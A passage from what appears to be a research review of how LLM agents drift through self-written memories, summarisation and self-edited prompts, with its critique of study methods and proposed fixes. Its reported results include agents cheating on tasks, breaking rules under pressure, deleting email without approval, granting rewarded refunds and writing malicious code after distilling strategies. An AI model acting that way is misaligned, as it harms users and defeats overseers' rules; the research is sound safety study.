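Here *k* is the number of programs each agent sees, *θ* is the probability that it cheats if exactly one of them is a cheat, and *u* is the probability that it passes when none is. If *k* is 5 and *θ* is 0.1, then on easy tasks where *u* is 0.8, *R* is 0.625 and cheating dies out. On hard tasks where *u* is 0.3, *R* is 1.67 and cheating spreads. The real chains followed this pattern. Honest solutions generally diluted the cheats on the full set of tasks, but cheats persisted in several chains of hard tasks, and one kind became more common with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

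### Persistence, pressure and preference

When *R* is below 1, honest work is an attractor for chains that start with a few cheats. The other experiments offer much less evidence of attractors. Agents with the same instructions often behaved differently because their records differed, which is closer to lock-in than to an attractor.

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that drift settles at an equilibrium. Over conversations of about ten turns, they measured the distance *D* between the token probabilities of three open models and those of GPT-4.1, and fitted:

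*D*ₜ₊₁ − *D*ₜ = *a* + *bD*ₜ

If *b* is negative, large distances tend to shrink, and the distance stops changing on average at −*a*/*b*. For Llama 3.1 8B this level was 20.4, or 17.6 when the researchers inserted two reminders of the goal. But *b* would also be negative if the model never drifted and the measurements were just noisy. With independent noise around a fixed average, a lower value usually follows a high one, and the expected value of *b* is −1. Two models at the same distance from GPT-4.1 can also behave differently, because they can differ from it in opposite ways.

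An agent may drift because it persists with whatever is in its record, yields to pressure from the messages it receives, or moves towards something its model prefers. Researchers need to separate these causes to identify an attractor in the agent's goals. Giving the agent the opposite record should reverse drift caused by persistence, and reversing the messages should reverse drift caused by pressure. Drift caused by a preference should keep the same direction after either change. Of these three causes, only a preference could bring agents with different records and messages to the same goal.

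Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, designed the best test of whether agents drift because of pressure or their own preferences. In some runs, they gave coding agents a rule that favoured one value over another, such as efficiency over security, and in others they gave the opposite rule. In half of the conditions, the code comments contained arguments against the rule. They ran each condition ten times, with 12 tasks per run.

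By the ninth task, GPT-5 mini was breaking the efficiency rule in every run in which the comments argued for security, but it drifted little when the rule required security and the comments argued for efficiency. GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 also drifted towards privacy much more than away from it. Pressure alone should have worked about equally well in both directions, so these differences are good but not conclusive evidence of a preference, because a warning about leaked data may be a stronger argument than a complaint about lost accuracy. Grok Code Fast 1, by contrast, broke the privacy rule under pressure.

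The conditions without hostile comments are the most relevant to an agent that rereads its own work. GPT-5 mini gave up its data-sharing rule almost completely under pressure from such comments, but followed it throughout when there was no pressure. It apparently preferred privacy, yet rereading its own record over 12 tasks did not shift its behavior toward privacy. Some agents did break the convenience rule more often over time without pressure, but a second model that checked for deliberate violations did not confirm that these were deliberate, so they were probably mistakes.

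None of these experiments separates all three causes. Saebo and colleagues didn't vary the starting record, and in the goal-reversal test the record and the messages pushed agents in the same direction. A complete test would start agents with opposite records, give them each goal in turn, and run them with messages for either side and with no messages. It would also need current models, since developers have replaced the ones used in both experiments. If agents with opposite records and no messages ended up making the same choices, that would be evidence of an attractor, and if each kept choosing in line with its own record, that would be lock-in.

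## How self-written memories change an agent's behaviour

The agents in the goal experiments reread the full record of their work. An agent that runs for weeks usually has only its notes, and each task takes it once around the same loop. It acts, summarises what happened, stores the summary, retrieves stored notes when a similar task arrives, and acts again. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, write each pass as an update:

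θ′ = *f*(θ, τ, *r*)

Here θ is everything about the agent that can change (in a pure memory loop, only its stored text), τ is the record of what it did, and *r* is the feedback it received.

An agent that writes its own memories can drift for three reasons. The model's prior leanings affect every action and every summary. Feedback affects which experiences the agent keeps and reuses. Summarising discards details, which can change later behaviour even if the model has no leanings and all feedback is equal. An experimenter could separate these causes by keeping the full record, so that no details are lost, and by shuffling the ratings, so that feedback no longer determines which experiences are kept. If agents that started with different notes still came to behave alike, the model's prior leanings would be the likely cause. None of the following experiments takes all three steps.

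### What the agent writes down

An agent first chooses what to note, and it can record a user's passing remark as a lasting trait. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested assistants that wrote their own notes after chats about everyday matters, such as organising a garage. When the user made a certain passing remark, the notes mentioned anxiety, numbers or forms in 78% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. When the same chat didn't include the remark, the notes mentioned them in at most 5% of cases.

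The effect on later answers was smaller. Assistants with these notes left out important information more often than assistants with no history, but notes from a chat without the remark often had much the same effect. The remark made a clear difference only for a DeepSeek model, which left out information eight percentage points more often with notes from a chat that included it than with notes from one that didn't.

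The wording of a claim also affects whether an agent saves it. In *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026), Hermes Agent saved a user's claim in 57% of runs when it was worded as a procedure and in 23% when it was worded as an opinion. For OpenClaw, the figures were 77% and 7%. Memory files may therefore fill up with procedures, which apply to more situations than a single opinion does.

Agents often lose track of who said something when they write notes. Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, combined seven sets of memory-writing instructions with seven models. In each combination, the model read pairs of conversations containing the same claim. The user stated the claim in one conversation, and in the other it came from somewhere else, such as a web tool or the assistant's own suggestion. In 48 of the 49 combinations, some notes presented a claim as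 the user's own when it wasn't. The remaining combination avoided this mistake only because it saved none of the claims from other sources. On average, the notes kept 26% of the claims the user hadn't made and misattributed about two thirds of those.

An agent's own suggestions matter most for a feedback loop. If the agent proposes moving a meeting and records this in its notes as the user's decision, it later follows its own suggestion as if it were the user's instruction.

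### One preference through several summaries

Lam and colleagues use an invented example to show how repeated summarising can change a preference. A user says, "I like mild spicy food." One summary shortens this to "likes spicy food", a later one changes it to "loves very spicy food", and the agent then suggests wings with ghost pepper, one of the hottest chillies. The first summary dropped only the word "mild", but later summaries could not restore it because the summariser no longer had the original sentence. The second added an enthusiasm the user never expressed.

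Suppose the agent then orders a few very hot dishes and nobody complains. When it next summarises its record, which now includes those orders, it may treat them as new evidence that the user loves heat. Deleting the original note might not help, since the agent could infer the same rule again from the orders. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this error reproduction. They found associations between agents' earlier and later rules, which fit this explanation but don't prove it.

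There is better evidence that rewriting makes claims stronger. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had models repeatedly paraphrase sentences from radiology reports. With Claude Haiku 4.5, 20% of the sentences sounded more certain after one pass and 40% after five. The share that sounded less certain hardly changed. If each pass had an independent 20% chance of strengthening a sentence, and no later pass undid the change, the figure after five would be 67%. The actual figure is probably lower because some sentences are easier to strengthen than others, or because later passes undo some of the changes. With scientific findings, most of the change happened on the first pass.

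Belem and colleagues also checked whether the models changed the certainty of claims to fit what they already believed. They asked the models about each scientific claim and found almost no relation between the answers and the changes in certainty, so the models' beliefs about the content don't seem to explain the shift. A learned habit of writing confidently might still explain it, and that habit would also be part of a model's prior in the broad sense.

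The clearest evidence that repeated summarising does harm comes from Zhang, Lin and colleagues' *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026). They took 19 grid puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without notes and had it write lessons from the correct solutions. When it wrote lessons from all the solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle, even after 50 rounds. When it revised its lessons after each puzzle, it solved only ten of the 19 by the tenth round. The solutions were the same in both cases, so the repeated revision must be the cause. The lessons often lost the conditions under which they applied.

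More capable agents had the same problem later on. Zhang and colleagues let coding agents manage their own memories over 400 steps. GPT-5.5 solved 78% of test puzzles without memory. With memory, it peaked at 80% and ended at 68%. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% to 58% and then fell to 48%. These agents became less competent, but nothing suggests that their goals changed.

When a summary drops a rule, the agent still knows its task but not that limit, which can look like a changed goal. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) examined 269 constraints that users had set in 44 real coding sessions. About 81% survived compaction, but instructions about how to work or what not to do disappeared about six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

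As in Chen's experiment, the harm comes from omitting rules, not from shortening the text. In *The Missing Boundary* (2026), agents overstepped their limits in 87% of runs when the compacted context omitted those limits, and in none when it kept them.

### When good ratings choose the memories

Many memory systems keep or retrieve the experiences that earned good feedback. This violates a condition of Griffiths and Kalish's result for populations, that no hypothesis has an advantage in being passed on.

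Suppose a service agent grants a share *p* of unreasonable refund requests. Customers give a good rating 90% of the time if they get the refund and 50% of the time if they don't. If the agent retrieves only well-rated cases and copies their proportions, its next share is:

*p*′ = 0.9*p* / (0.9*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*))

Each round multiplies the odds of a refund by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. Starting from 10%, the share of refunds rises to 17%, 26%, 39% and 54%, and reaches about 98% after ten rounds. This can happen even if the model has no leaning towards refunds and the notes are accurate. But an agent that has never granted such a refund stays at zero, because it has no well-rated example to copy.

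Shao and colleagues observed something similar when they simulated 100 rounds of customer service with the open model Qwen2.5-72B. They tested the agent on ten queries after every ten rounds. Its safety stayed stable until it collapsed at round 60. According to the logs, the agent granted one unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60, received a high rating, and then treated refunds as a way to get high ratings. In separate experiments where they trained models on the models' own outputs, safety declined gradually.

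Based on the logs, feedback most likely caused the collapse. A second run in which the same refund earned a low rating would have tested this directly. Each check also used only ten queries, too few to show exactly when the change began.

Shao and colleagues compared models using 40 sets of memories they wrote, which recorded past actions and their ratings in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In one medical case, the recorded actions that reassured patients had earned good ratings, and Gemini 2.5 Pro then told a user who had been shot to breathe deeply. Several leading models gave unsafe answers in more than 60% of cases with these memories, and no model did so without them.

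Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a report from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, repeated this kind of test on 11 newer models. These are the average shares of unsafe answers:

| Area | No memories | With rewarded memories | With memories and a safety reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 48% | 81% | 54% |
| Customer service | 1% | 89% | 80% |
| Medicine | 0% | 64% | 55% |
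| Finance | 1% | 32% | 24% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe answers in any condition, so the averages for the other ten models are higher than the averages for all eleven. In sales, much of the unsafe behaviour appeared before the models had any memories, which suggests they were already inclined towards it. In customer service, almost all of it appeared only when the models had memories.

Researchers prepared the memories, so faulty summarising by the agents can't explain these results. But the tests don't show how much the ratings mattered. The models might have copied the same past actions even without ratings, just as agents in the goal experiments tended to continue whatever was in their record.

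### Less caution after ordinary work

An agent's notes can make it less cautious even when they have nothing to do with harmful requests. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent, built on the open model Qwen3-Coder-480B, work on real software bugs for three rounds and distil strategies from its attempts. They then asked it to write malicious code. The agent refused 99.4% of the requests without the strategies and 54.4% with them, while the share it successfully carried out rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. With the strategies, it neither refused nor successfully carried out the remaining quarter of requests.

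The weights were the same before and after, so the strategies in the context must have caused the change. It's less clear why they had this effect. The agent may have kept whatever helped it finish tasks, or its summaries may have left out reasons for caution. Any long text about getting code to work might also have had the same effect, regardless of who wrote it. Giving the agent another agent's strategies, or unrelated coding notes of the same length, would help separate these explanations.

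*SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that could update themselves with copies that couldn't. The agents worked as personal assistants with access to a fictional user's emails, calendar, finances and health records. In each sequence, an agent first did ordinary tasks and could revise its memory, instructions or tools, depending on the test. It then faced new tasks that it could complete safely, but where its earlier habits might cause harm. The study used Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.6 Luna.

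The updated agents failed 316 of 720 safety tests, and their unchanged copies failed none. This is partly because the software searched for tests that the unchanged copy passed and the updated agent failed. Across all the tests the software tried during its search, the updated agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%) and the unchanged copies failed 833 (24%). That comparison is fairer, although the software was still looking for failures by the updated agents.

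Agents that could change only how they handled memory failed 37% of the final tests, with rates ranging from 19% for Grok 4.3 to 70% for Kimi K2.5. Failures often followed an update that removed information about when or where something applied. Feedback may also have contributed, since the agents saw ratings of how well they completed tasks but never of how safely they worked. Self-updating raised the share of tasks completed from 36% to 47%. The paired design lets Das and colleagues attribute the additional failures to the update process as a whole, but they acknowledge that they can't trace them to a particular note.

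Even an accurate note can cause harm when it is irrelevant to the task. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, gave eight models stored facts about a user's personality, such as impatience or concern about costs. The models then chose worse settings for their tools in 38% to 83% of cases where the preference was irrelevant, compared with 5% to 12% with neutral memories. The researchers had refined the scenarios to provoke this effect, so the rates in everyday use are probably lower.

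### Values that change before anyone measures drift

Much of this evidence concerns rules and safety on particular tasks. Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026), in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, looked at broader values. They based about 1,200 personas on respondents to the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs. Each persona had a position on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from survival values, which put security first, to self-expression. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the small open model Gemma 4 E4B played the personas, which talked in pairs about subjects such as the retirement age. After each conversation, each agent added a summary to its memory, including an estimate of how the discussion had affected its values.

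Only 1.9% to 6.4% of the personas drifted, depending on the model, over an average of about six conversations. But just 32% to 45% clearly expressed their assigned values in the first two conversations.

Atif and colleagues measured drift by comparing the first two conversations with the whole history. This can miss an early move towards the model's defaults. Suppose a persona's assigned position is 1, the model's default is −1, and each conversation leaves a fraction *s* of the distance between the persona and that default. After *t* conversations, its position is:

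*x*ₜ = −1 + 2*s*ᵗ

| | Fast move (*s* = 0.2) | Slow move (*s* = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Average position in the first two conversations | −0.76 | 0.71 |
| Average position in all six conversations | −0.92 | 0.41 |
| Measured drift | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Actual distance from the assigned position at the end | 2.00 | 0.94 |

The fast-moving persona has lost all of its assigned values, but its measured drift is only about half that of the slow one because most of its movement happened before the baseline was set.

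Accumulated memories can't explain the early failures, because the agents had hardly any at that point. The models' own biases are a plausible cause. For all three models, the share of personas with both traditional and survival values rose from 10% in the assigned profiles to between 18% and 39% in the final ones. The most common shift, from a balanced position towards survival values, also appeared in a smaller test with 82 personas that had no demographic details. In that test, 71% of GPT-4o's personas expressed their assigned values at the start, compared with 44% in the main experiment. Details such as nationality and occupation may therefore have made the model less likely to express the assigned values.

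The shared direction may have other explanations. One model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored all the personas, and its scores may be biased towards survival values in these conversations. Many of the topics, such as unemployment benefits and fair prices for farmers, also naturally lead to talk about security.

The low drift afterwards fits the theory's prediction for a chain with an anchor. The agents reread their assigned profile before every conversation, so they could settle early at a point between that profile and the model's defaults and stay there. The experiment doesn't show how their memories would have affected them without the profile.

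### Source labels and fixed copies

The easiest remedy is to tell an agent that its memories are for reference and that it must decide for itself. This raised the refusal rate of Shao and colleagues' coding agent from 54.4% to only 66.9%. In their 40 prepared cases, it reduced the share of unsafe answers from 71.8% to 51.4%.

Recording the source of each memory worked much better in Zhan and colleagues' tests. Their software predicted which message each note came from and stored a label stating whether the user had authorised it. With these labels, the share of cases with an unauthorised action fell from 16.9% to zero, while the agent's success rate on legitimate tasks stayed at about 40%. This is strong evidence that source labels can stop an agent from treating its own suggestions as instructions. But the test covered only one pass through the loop, so it doesn't show whether the labels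 would survive months of rewriting.

Labelling rules before memory is compressed also helps to preserve them. In *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (2026), software that looked for rules after compression and restored the missing ones closed only about half of the gap in how many survived. Closing the rest required labels, because many rules were worded as plain statements, without words like "never" or "must" for the software to find.

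Repeating a rule once after compaction may not be enough to make an agent follow it. In *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), an agent cleaning up an inbox needed the user's approval before deleting anything. It made no unapproved deletions in 100 sessions before compaction, but made them in 30 of those sessions afterwards. When the user restated the rule in the first message after compaction, the agent still made unapproved deletions in 13 sessions.

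Lam and colleagues propose keeping a log that the agent can't change and regularly correcting the memory against it. If each summary adds an error of at most ε, the total error after *T* summaries can reach *T*ε. Correcting the memory every *N* summaries limits the total to about *N*ε, plus whatever the correction misses. With nightly summaries and a weekly correction, the limit after a year would be about 7ε instead of 365ε. But this assumes that every correction works equally well, and Lam and colleagues haven't tested the system. A strict check could also reject real changes, such as a user's new address.

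Experiments with full records support part of this idea. Zhang and colleagues' agents were about twice as accurate when they could keep records of past attempts as when they had to turn those records into lessons. Wang and colleagues also kept the records, but had the agent write new guidance for each task and then discard it. Averaged over three models and three sets of tasks, this agent succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 54% for one that only reread old records and 49% for one that kept its rules. The agent that discarded its guidance could also choose between different ways of using its records, so discarding old rules may not explain the whole gain.

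A full record preserves details, but it also preserves the agent's past actions. If a faulty note led the agent to order very hot food for a month, the record would contain all of those orders. To correct the mistake, the agent would have to give more weight to the user's original sentence than to everything it had done since.

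## What agents do when they can rewrite their own instructions

An agent that can edit its standing instructions could change its priorities more directly than one that only keeps notes. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) had six models write their own system prompts, starting from an empty one, and decide when to stop revising. This experiment is the closest to a direct test of whether an agent's values end up at its prior.

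### Drafting, testing and stopping

At each step, the model read its current system prompt and a message from the version that had written it. It drafted a new prompt, held conversations with a copy of itself running on the draft, and noted what it found. It could then commit the draft as the prompt for the next step, reject it and try again, or declare that it was finished. No person or outside test scored the drafts.

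The model also received one of three directives at every step. Under "freedom" it had no goal, under "happiness" it had to make itself happier, and under "improvement" it had to make itself better in whatever sense it chose. All three directives described stopping as acceptable. Stroganov ran each combination of model and directive three times, for a total of 54 runs and 3,727 test conversations, and normally ended a run after 20 revisions.

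The table shows how many runs ended with the model declaring that it was finished.

| Model | Freedom | Happiness | Improvement | All runs | Drafts rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 100% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 100% | 68% |
| Grok-4 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 67% | 18% |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 44% | 16% |
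| Gemini 3 Pro | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 22% | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 11% | 4% |

Stopping depended more on the model than on the directive, although the directive made a large difference to Grok-4 and GPT-5.1. The exact rates are uncertain, because one different outcome would change the rate for a given model and directive by 33 percentage points. Some runs might also have stopped later if they hadn't been limited to 20 revisions. To check this, Stroganov let one GPT-4o improvement run continue to 101 revisions, and it still didn't stop.

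Models that rejected many of their own drafts tended to stop, though Gemini was an exception. In several runs, Claude Opus 4.5 asked whether it was improving anything or just "rearranging deck chairs". But none of the 631 notes and explanations from the improvement runs considered that one answer might look better than another by luck. The models judged each test from a single conversation. If two prompts are equally good, the new one will look better about half the time, so a model that trusts these comparisons can keep finding apparent improvements indefinitely.

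Once a model declares convergence, it stops editing its prompt, so the declaration is an absorbing state in Markov chain terms. In six of their 18 runs, the two Claude models ended with the first prompt they committed. Those prompts were stable because editing had stopped, so their stability isn't evidence of an attractor.

### Ways of not stopping

GPT-4o mostly replaced words in its prompt. In the 50th revision of its long run, it kept the same eight sections but changed "Enhanced" to "Unbounded" and "Innovative" to "Pioneering", and described the result as a significant improvement. The prompt stayed between 200 and 300 words for most of the run, but about 30% of its distinct words were new at each revision.

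Grok-4 kept adding virtues to a list. One of its revisions added only the words "health literacy", which it called "a genuine step forward".

Gemini invented a new persona at each step and criticised the previous one. In one happiness run, it replaced the Weaver with the Gardener on the grounds that a tapestry is dead and can't grow, then replaced the Gardener with the Resonator because tending a garden felt like a responsibility. The main personas came back every four or five revisions. Wordings recurred in a similar way in the paraphrasing loops, where the model also had to produce something different from what it had just read.

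GPT-5.1 filled its happiness prompts with permissions, such as permission to feel glad or to like how it works. One was permission to stop "without second-guessing", but the model kept adding more until its longest prompt reached 2,813 words.

### Whether the revisions changed the answers

Stroganov tested a sample of the improvement revisions with a blind audit. For each one, the model answered one of its own test questions twice, once under the old prompt and once under the new one. Running on the old prompt, the model then chose the better answer without being told which prompt had produced it. It judged every pair again with the order swapped, and a verdict counted only if it chose the same answer both times.

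| Model | New prompt better | Old prompt better | Choice changed with the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 20 |

GPT-5.1's revisions made its answers worse more often than better, apparently because its longer prompts led to wordier and less concrete answers. The Claude models' good results come mostly from their first prompts, which were compared with having no prompt. Their later revisions did no better than chance, though there were only six comparisons.

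None of the 20 GPT-4o revisions produced an answer that the judge, also GPT-4o, reliably preferred. Stroganov concludes that GPT-4o kept rewriting its prompt while its answers stayed the same. The result is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the judge could have missed real differences. It saw each pair twice, with the order swapped, and chose a different answer the second time in all 20 pairs. A judge that guessed at random would change its choice in about half of the pairs, so 20 changes in a row would happen about once in a million attempts. GPT-4o must therefore have chosen by position.

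The audit also compared only neighbouring versions. Changes too small to notice between two versions could add up over a hundred revisions, and comparing answers under the first and last prompts would reveal this. The judge chose the more useful answer, so the audit could have missed a change in priorities that left both answers equally useful.

### Values that recurred and values that disappeared

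To find out which values the models wrote into their prompts, Stroganov had a model split the first and last prompt of every run into short statements and name the value each one promoted. A value counted as shared if it appeared in at least five of the nine runs of every model. Clarity, curiosity and honesty met this standard. Helpfulness narrowly missed it because it appeared in only four of GPT-4o's runs. The Claude models and GPT-5.1 often valued admitting uncertainty, while the other three rarely mentioned it. No model wrote a value favouring deception, manipulation or the pursuit of power.

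The first prompts already contained the shared values. Later revisions most often added adaptability, safety and care. But Stroganov also tracked keywords for honesty, helpfulness, safety and uncertainty, and in 22 of the 54 runs at least one of these groups disappeared after appearing in an earlier prompt. Six runs produced only one prompt, so they couldn't drop anything. Excluding them, the rate is 22 of 48, or 46%.

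An agent may keep a value even after deleting the keywords for it from its prompt. In one happiness run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 cut its prompt from 269 words to eight: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." The new prompt had no keywords for helpfulness or uncertainty, but the model may have remained just as helpful and as open about its doubts.

### How similar the final prompts were

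Stroganov also recorded which of 14 groups of value keywords each final prompt contained, and compared prompts using the Jaccard overlap. For two sets *A* and *B*, this is the number of items they share divided by the number of different items in both together:

*J*(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

If one prompt mentions honesty, curiosity, care and clarity, and another mentions honesty, curiosity and safety, they share two of the five values mentioned in total, so the overlap is 0.4. Identical sets of values score 1, and sets with nothing in common score 0.

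Final prompts by the same model had an average overlap of 0.59, compared with 0.48 for prompts by different models. The difference is far too consistent to be chance, but it's modest, and prompt length probably explains part of it. A short prompt that mentions only honesty and curiosity has an overlap of 2/12, or 0.17, with a long prompt that mentions those two values and ten others, even though the two prompts don't conflict. GPT-5.1 wrote the longest prompts, and their overlap with each other was 0.77. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, which wrote very short happiness prompts, the overlap was 0.28, below the 0.48 average for different models.

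Stroganov then asked the models what they valued, with no system prompt and no revising. Google no longer offered the Gemini model, but for each of the other five, the final prompts were closer to the model's own answers than to other models' answers. The margins ranged from 0.03 for Grok-4 to 0.17 for GPT-4o. Without a system prompt, the models usually mentioned 11 to 13 of the 14 groups, so their answers couldn't differ much by this measure, and the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

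### Whether the values converged on the prior

These results fit the idea that a model's values converge on its prior. The same few values recurred from an empty start under three directives, and each model's final prompts resembled its self-description from before the loop.

But this is weak evidence of convergence because the model started with nothing to read. It wrote its first prompt from its own leanings, so the chain began at the prior. Griffiths and Kalish's theorem predicts that such a chain stays there on average. A model that simply kept whatever it wrote first would also end with prompts that resemble its prior, so the experiment can't distinguish attraction to the prior from lock-in of the first prompt.

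The agreement between the six models is weaker evidence than it seems, because they aren't independent cases. Their developers trained them on overlapping text to do similar jobs. Their training data also contains many descriptions of AI assistants, most of which praise honesty and clarity. A model could produce these words because its training makes them likely in a system prompt, even if its choices show different priorities. The experiment measured only stated values, and the audit didn't test whether the models acted on them.

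The directives also affected what the prompts said. On average, 99% of a model's prompts mentioned the user under "improvement", but only 31% did under "happiness". In one happiness run, GPT-4o began by describing itself as an AI without human emotions and ended with "In the boundless dance of existence, I find deep joy". Because the directive was repeated at every step, the loop resembled the anchored chain, which settles at a mixture of the prior and the instruction.

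Giving a model a first prompt that conflicts with its usual values would help separate attraction, where the model's leanings shape the final prompt, from lock-in, where the starting prompt does. An experimenter could start with a prompt that values flattery, secrecy and quick answers, and let the model revise it repeatedly. Final prompts like those from an empty start would point to attraction, while prompts that still valued flattery would point to lock-in. Swapping final prompts between two models would be a finer test, since under attraction each model should gradually turn the other's prompt into one like its own. The experimenter would also have to set tasks where the old and new values require different choices, because a model might restore the word "honesty" to its prompt and still flatter people.

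### Opposite values in coding agents

Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026), in *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, started agents with opposite values. They measured the agents' programs, not the text of their values. The agents ran on Claude Opus 5 and improved a program over 15 sessions. Each session began with an empty context, so only the code and notes carried over. The agents also reread a values statement of about 130 words, based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of human values. The "openness" statement favoured bold transformations, and the "conservation" statement favoured small, well-tested steps. These values are closer to working styles than to moral values, but they apply to any task.

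In the main experiment, the agents couldn't change their statement of values. Over six tasks, a run with openness values outscored a run without values about 69% of the time, while runs with conservation values usually scored lower than runs without values. A statement of similar length about rain, birdsong and winter light made no detectable difference overall, so the content must have mattered more than the length.

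Agents with different values also wrote different programs. One task was to draw a polygon that encloses as many mackerel and as few sardines as possible. All ten openness programs could search freely over connected regions or used a related method that divides the map with cuts, while all ten conservation programs used only a simpler search by columns. The programs became easier to tell apart over time. Among a program's five closest neighbours in coding style, the share from agents with the same values rose from 20% after the first session to 33% after the fifteenth, compared with about 15% expected by chance. Most of that increase disappeared when Liang and colleagues adjusted for code length.

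The statements had less influence when the task left the agent fewer choices. In the number puzzle 2048, average scores under different values were 1.81 standard deviations apart when the agent could redesign the whole program, and 0.70 when it could only adjust the settings of a fixed search engine.

In a further experiment on the fish task, the agents could rewrite their values in every session. These are the average scores over ten runs:

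| Starting values | Agent can't edit them | Agent can edit them |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 571,927 | 557,242 |
| No values | 550,220 | 552,375 |
| Conservation | 511,544 | 536,851 |

The gap between the openness and conservation groups shrank from about 60,000 points to about 20,000, and both groups moved closer to the agents that had started without values. We would expect agents with opposing starting values to converge like this if there were an attractor.

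Another good explanation is that the task drew the agents together, as outside evidence does in the theory, and that the model's own leanings had little to do with it. All the agents worked on the same problem and saw scores from the same test, so they may have learned the same practical lessons, which then crowded out their original values. The revised statements grew to several times their original length, and most became highly specific to the task. Comparing them with a different model's revised statements on the same task would help to distinguish the two explanations, because that model would have different leanings but learn the same lessons.

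### Ruthless characters with editable morals

In *MicroVerse*, Ng, Joshi and colleagues (2026) gave agents starting values that conflict with a typical assistant's training. They placed 25 characters, all played by Claude Haiku 4.5, in a simulated desert where they competed for water. The characters ranged from deeply helpful to ruthless. Each had a fixed original profile and an editable copy, which listed its values, personality, goals and moral limits. The character could revise the copy once it had stored enough important memories.

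In three runs with different thresholds for revising, only eight of 75 agents changed their profiles. The ruthless group had a net gain of two limits that protected others in each of two runs, and no net gain in the third. The most helpful group had no net change in any run. The ruthless characters moved in the direction we would expect from training towards helpfulness, but by only a few sentences.

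Ng and colleagues point out that the setup may have encouraged these changes. The agents saw their original and current profiles side by side and had to decide whether they had changed, which may suggest to them that a good story includes some moral growth. Many agents also died before they could revise anything. One ruthless character began with no moral limits, so it could only add some. Simply counting limits would also have been misleading, because in one earlier run the ruthless group gained a net nine limits, but only one of them protected other people. Separating the model's leanings from the effects of the story would require agents without assigned characters, and the experiment had none.

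### Restoring the original self-description

The obvious way to repair an agent that has rewritten its character file is to restore the old version. *Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) tested whether this also restores the old behaviour. An agent based on GPT-4.1 mini started with a self-description that told it to answer carefully and be open about uncertainty. Tallam replaced this with one that asked for short, decisive answers, let the agent store memories, then restored the original description but kept the memories. Another model scored how decisive the agent's answers were on five workplace dilemmas, such as whether to release a barely tested fix.

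The score was 2.0 with the original description, 7.0 with the edited one and the memories, and 5.4 after the original came back. The share of the change that remained was therefore:

(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

This doesn't show that the edited description had a lasting effect. The memories came from conversations in which users asked for fast answers with few caveats, and one user told the agent to remember that speed mattered more than completeness. An agent that reads such requests has a good reason to be brief, even if nobody edited its description. To isolate the effect of the edit, Tallam would have needed an agent that had the same conversations under the original description.

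A second experiment avoided this problem by using 50 general technical questions and answers as the memories. Tallam wrote them in advance, so the agents were not rereading their own notes. With GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, restoring the original description still left about 80% of the change in the meaning of the answers. But these answers were about as far from the original ones as the answers the agent gave with the edited description and no memories.

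Tallam warns that adding any text to the context might change the answers this much, and that the short technical answers may have encouraged a brief style. The experiment did not test restoring the description and clearing the memories together. For an agent whose only changes are in text, doing both would recreate the original input exactly, and so the original behavior. A useful comparison would replace the memories with unrelated text of the same length, which Tallam plans to do in a larger study.

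Restoring an agent's missing instructions can fully correct its behavior. In *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, Fraile Navarro (2026) investigated an OpenClaw agent named Paul, based on Claude Opus 4.5, that had begun to refer to Paul as someone else. A software fault had left Paul's description out of the system prompt after the first turn of each session. When Fraile Navarro reproduced the fault, the agent failed to respond properly as Paul in 37 of 40 sessions after automatic check-ins. It failed in none of the 20 sessions where the software included the description on every turn. Restoring the description worked in every session in which Fraile Navarro tried it, including five where the agent had just been treating Paul as someone else.

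The fault involved the agent's identity, not its values, but it suggests why Tallam's first repair fell short. Nothing in Paul's earlier conversation conflicted with being Paul, whereas the memories in Tallam's first experiment directly contradicted the restored description. Someone who restores an agent's instructions should therefore also check its notes for anything that contradicts them.

An agent can chat normally even if the repair hasn't worked. In Fraile Navarro's experiments, some agents without the description went back to normal conversation once the user objected. When asked who they were, all 17 agents that had kept the description answered as Paul, but only one of the 18 without it did. Most of the others without it said they were Claude, the model's default identity.

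## What happens when models are trained on their own outputs

When a developer trains a model on text that an agent wrote, the model's weights change, so restoring the agent's old files no longer restores its old behaviour. Every conversation with the model uses the new weights, including conversations with people whose agents wrote none of the text.

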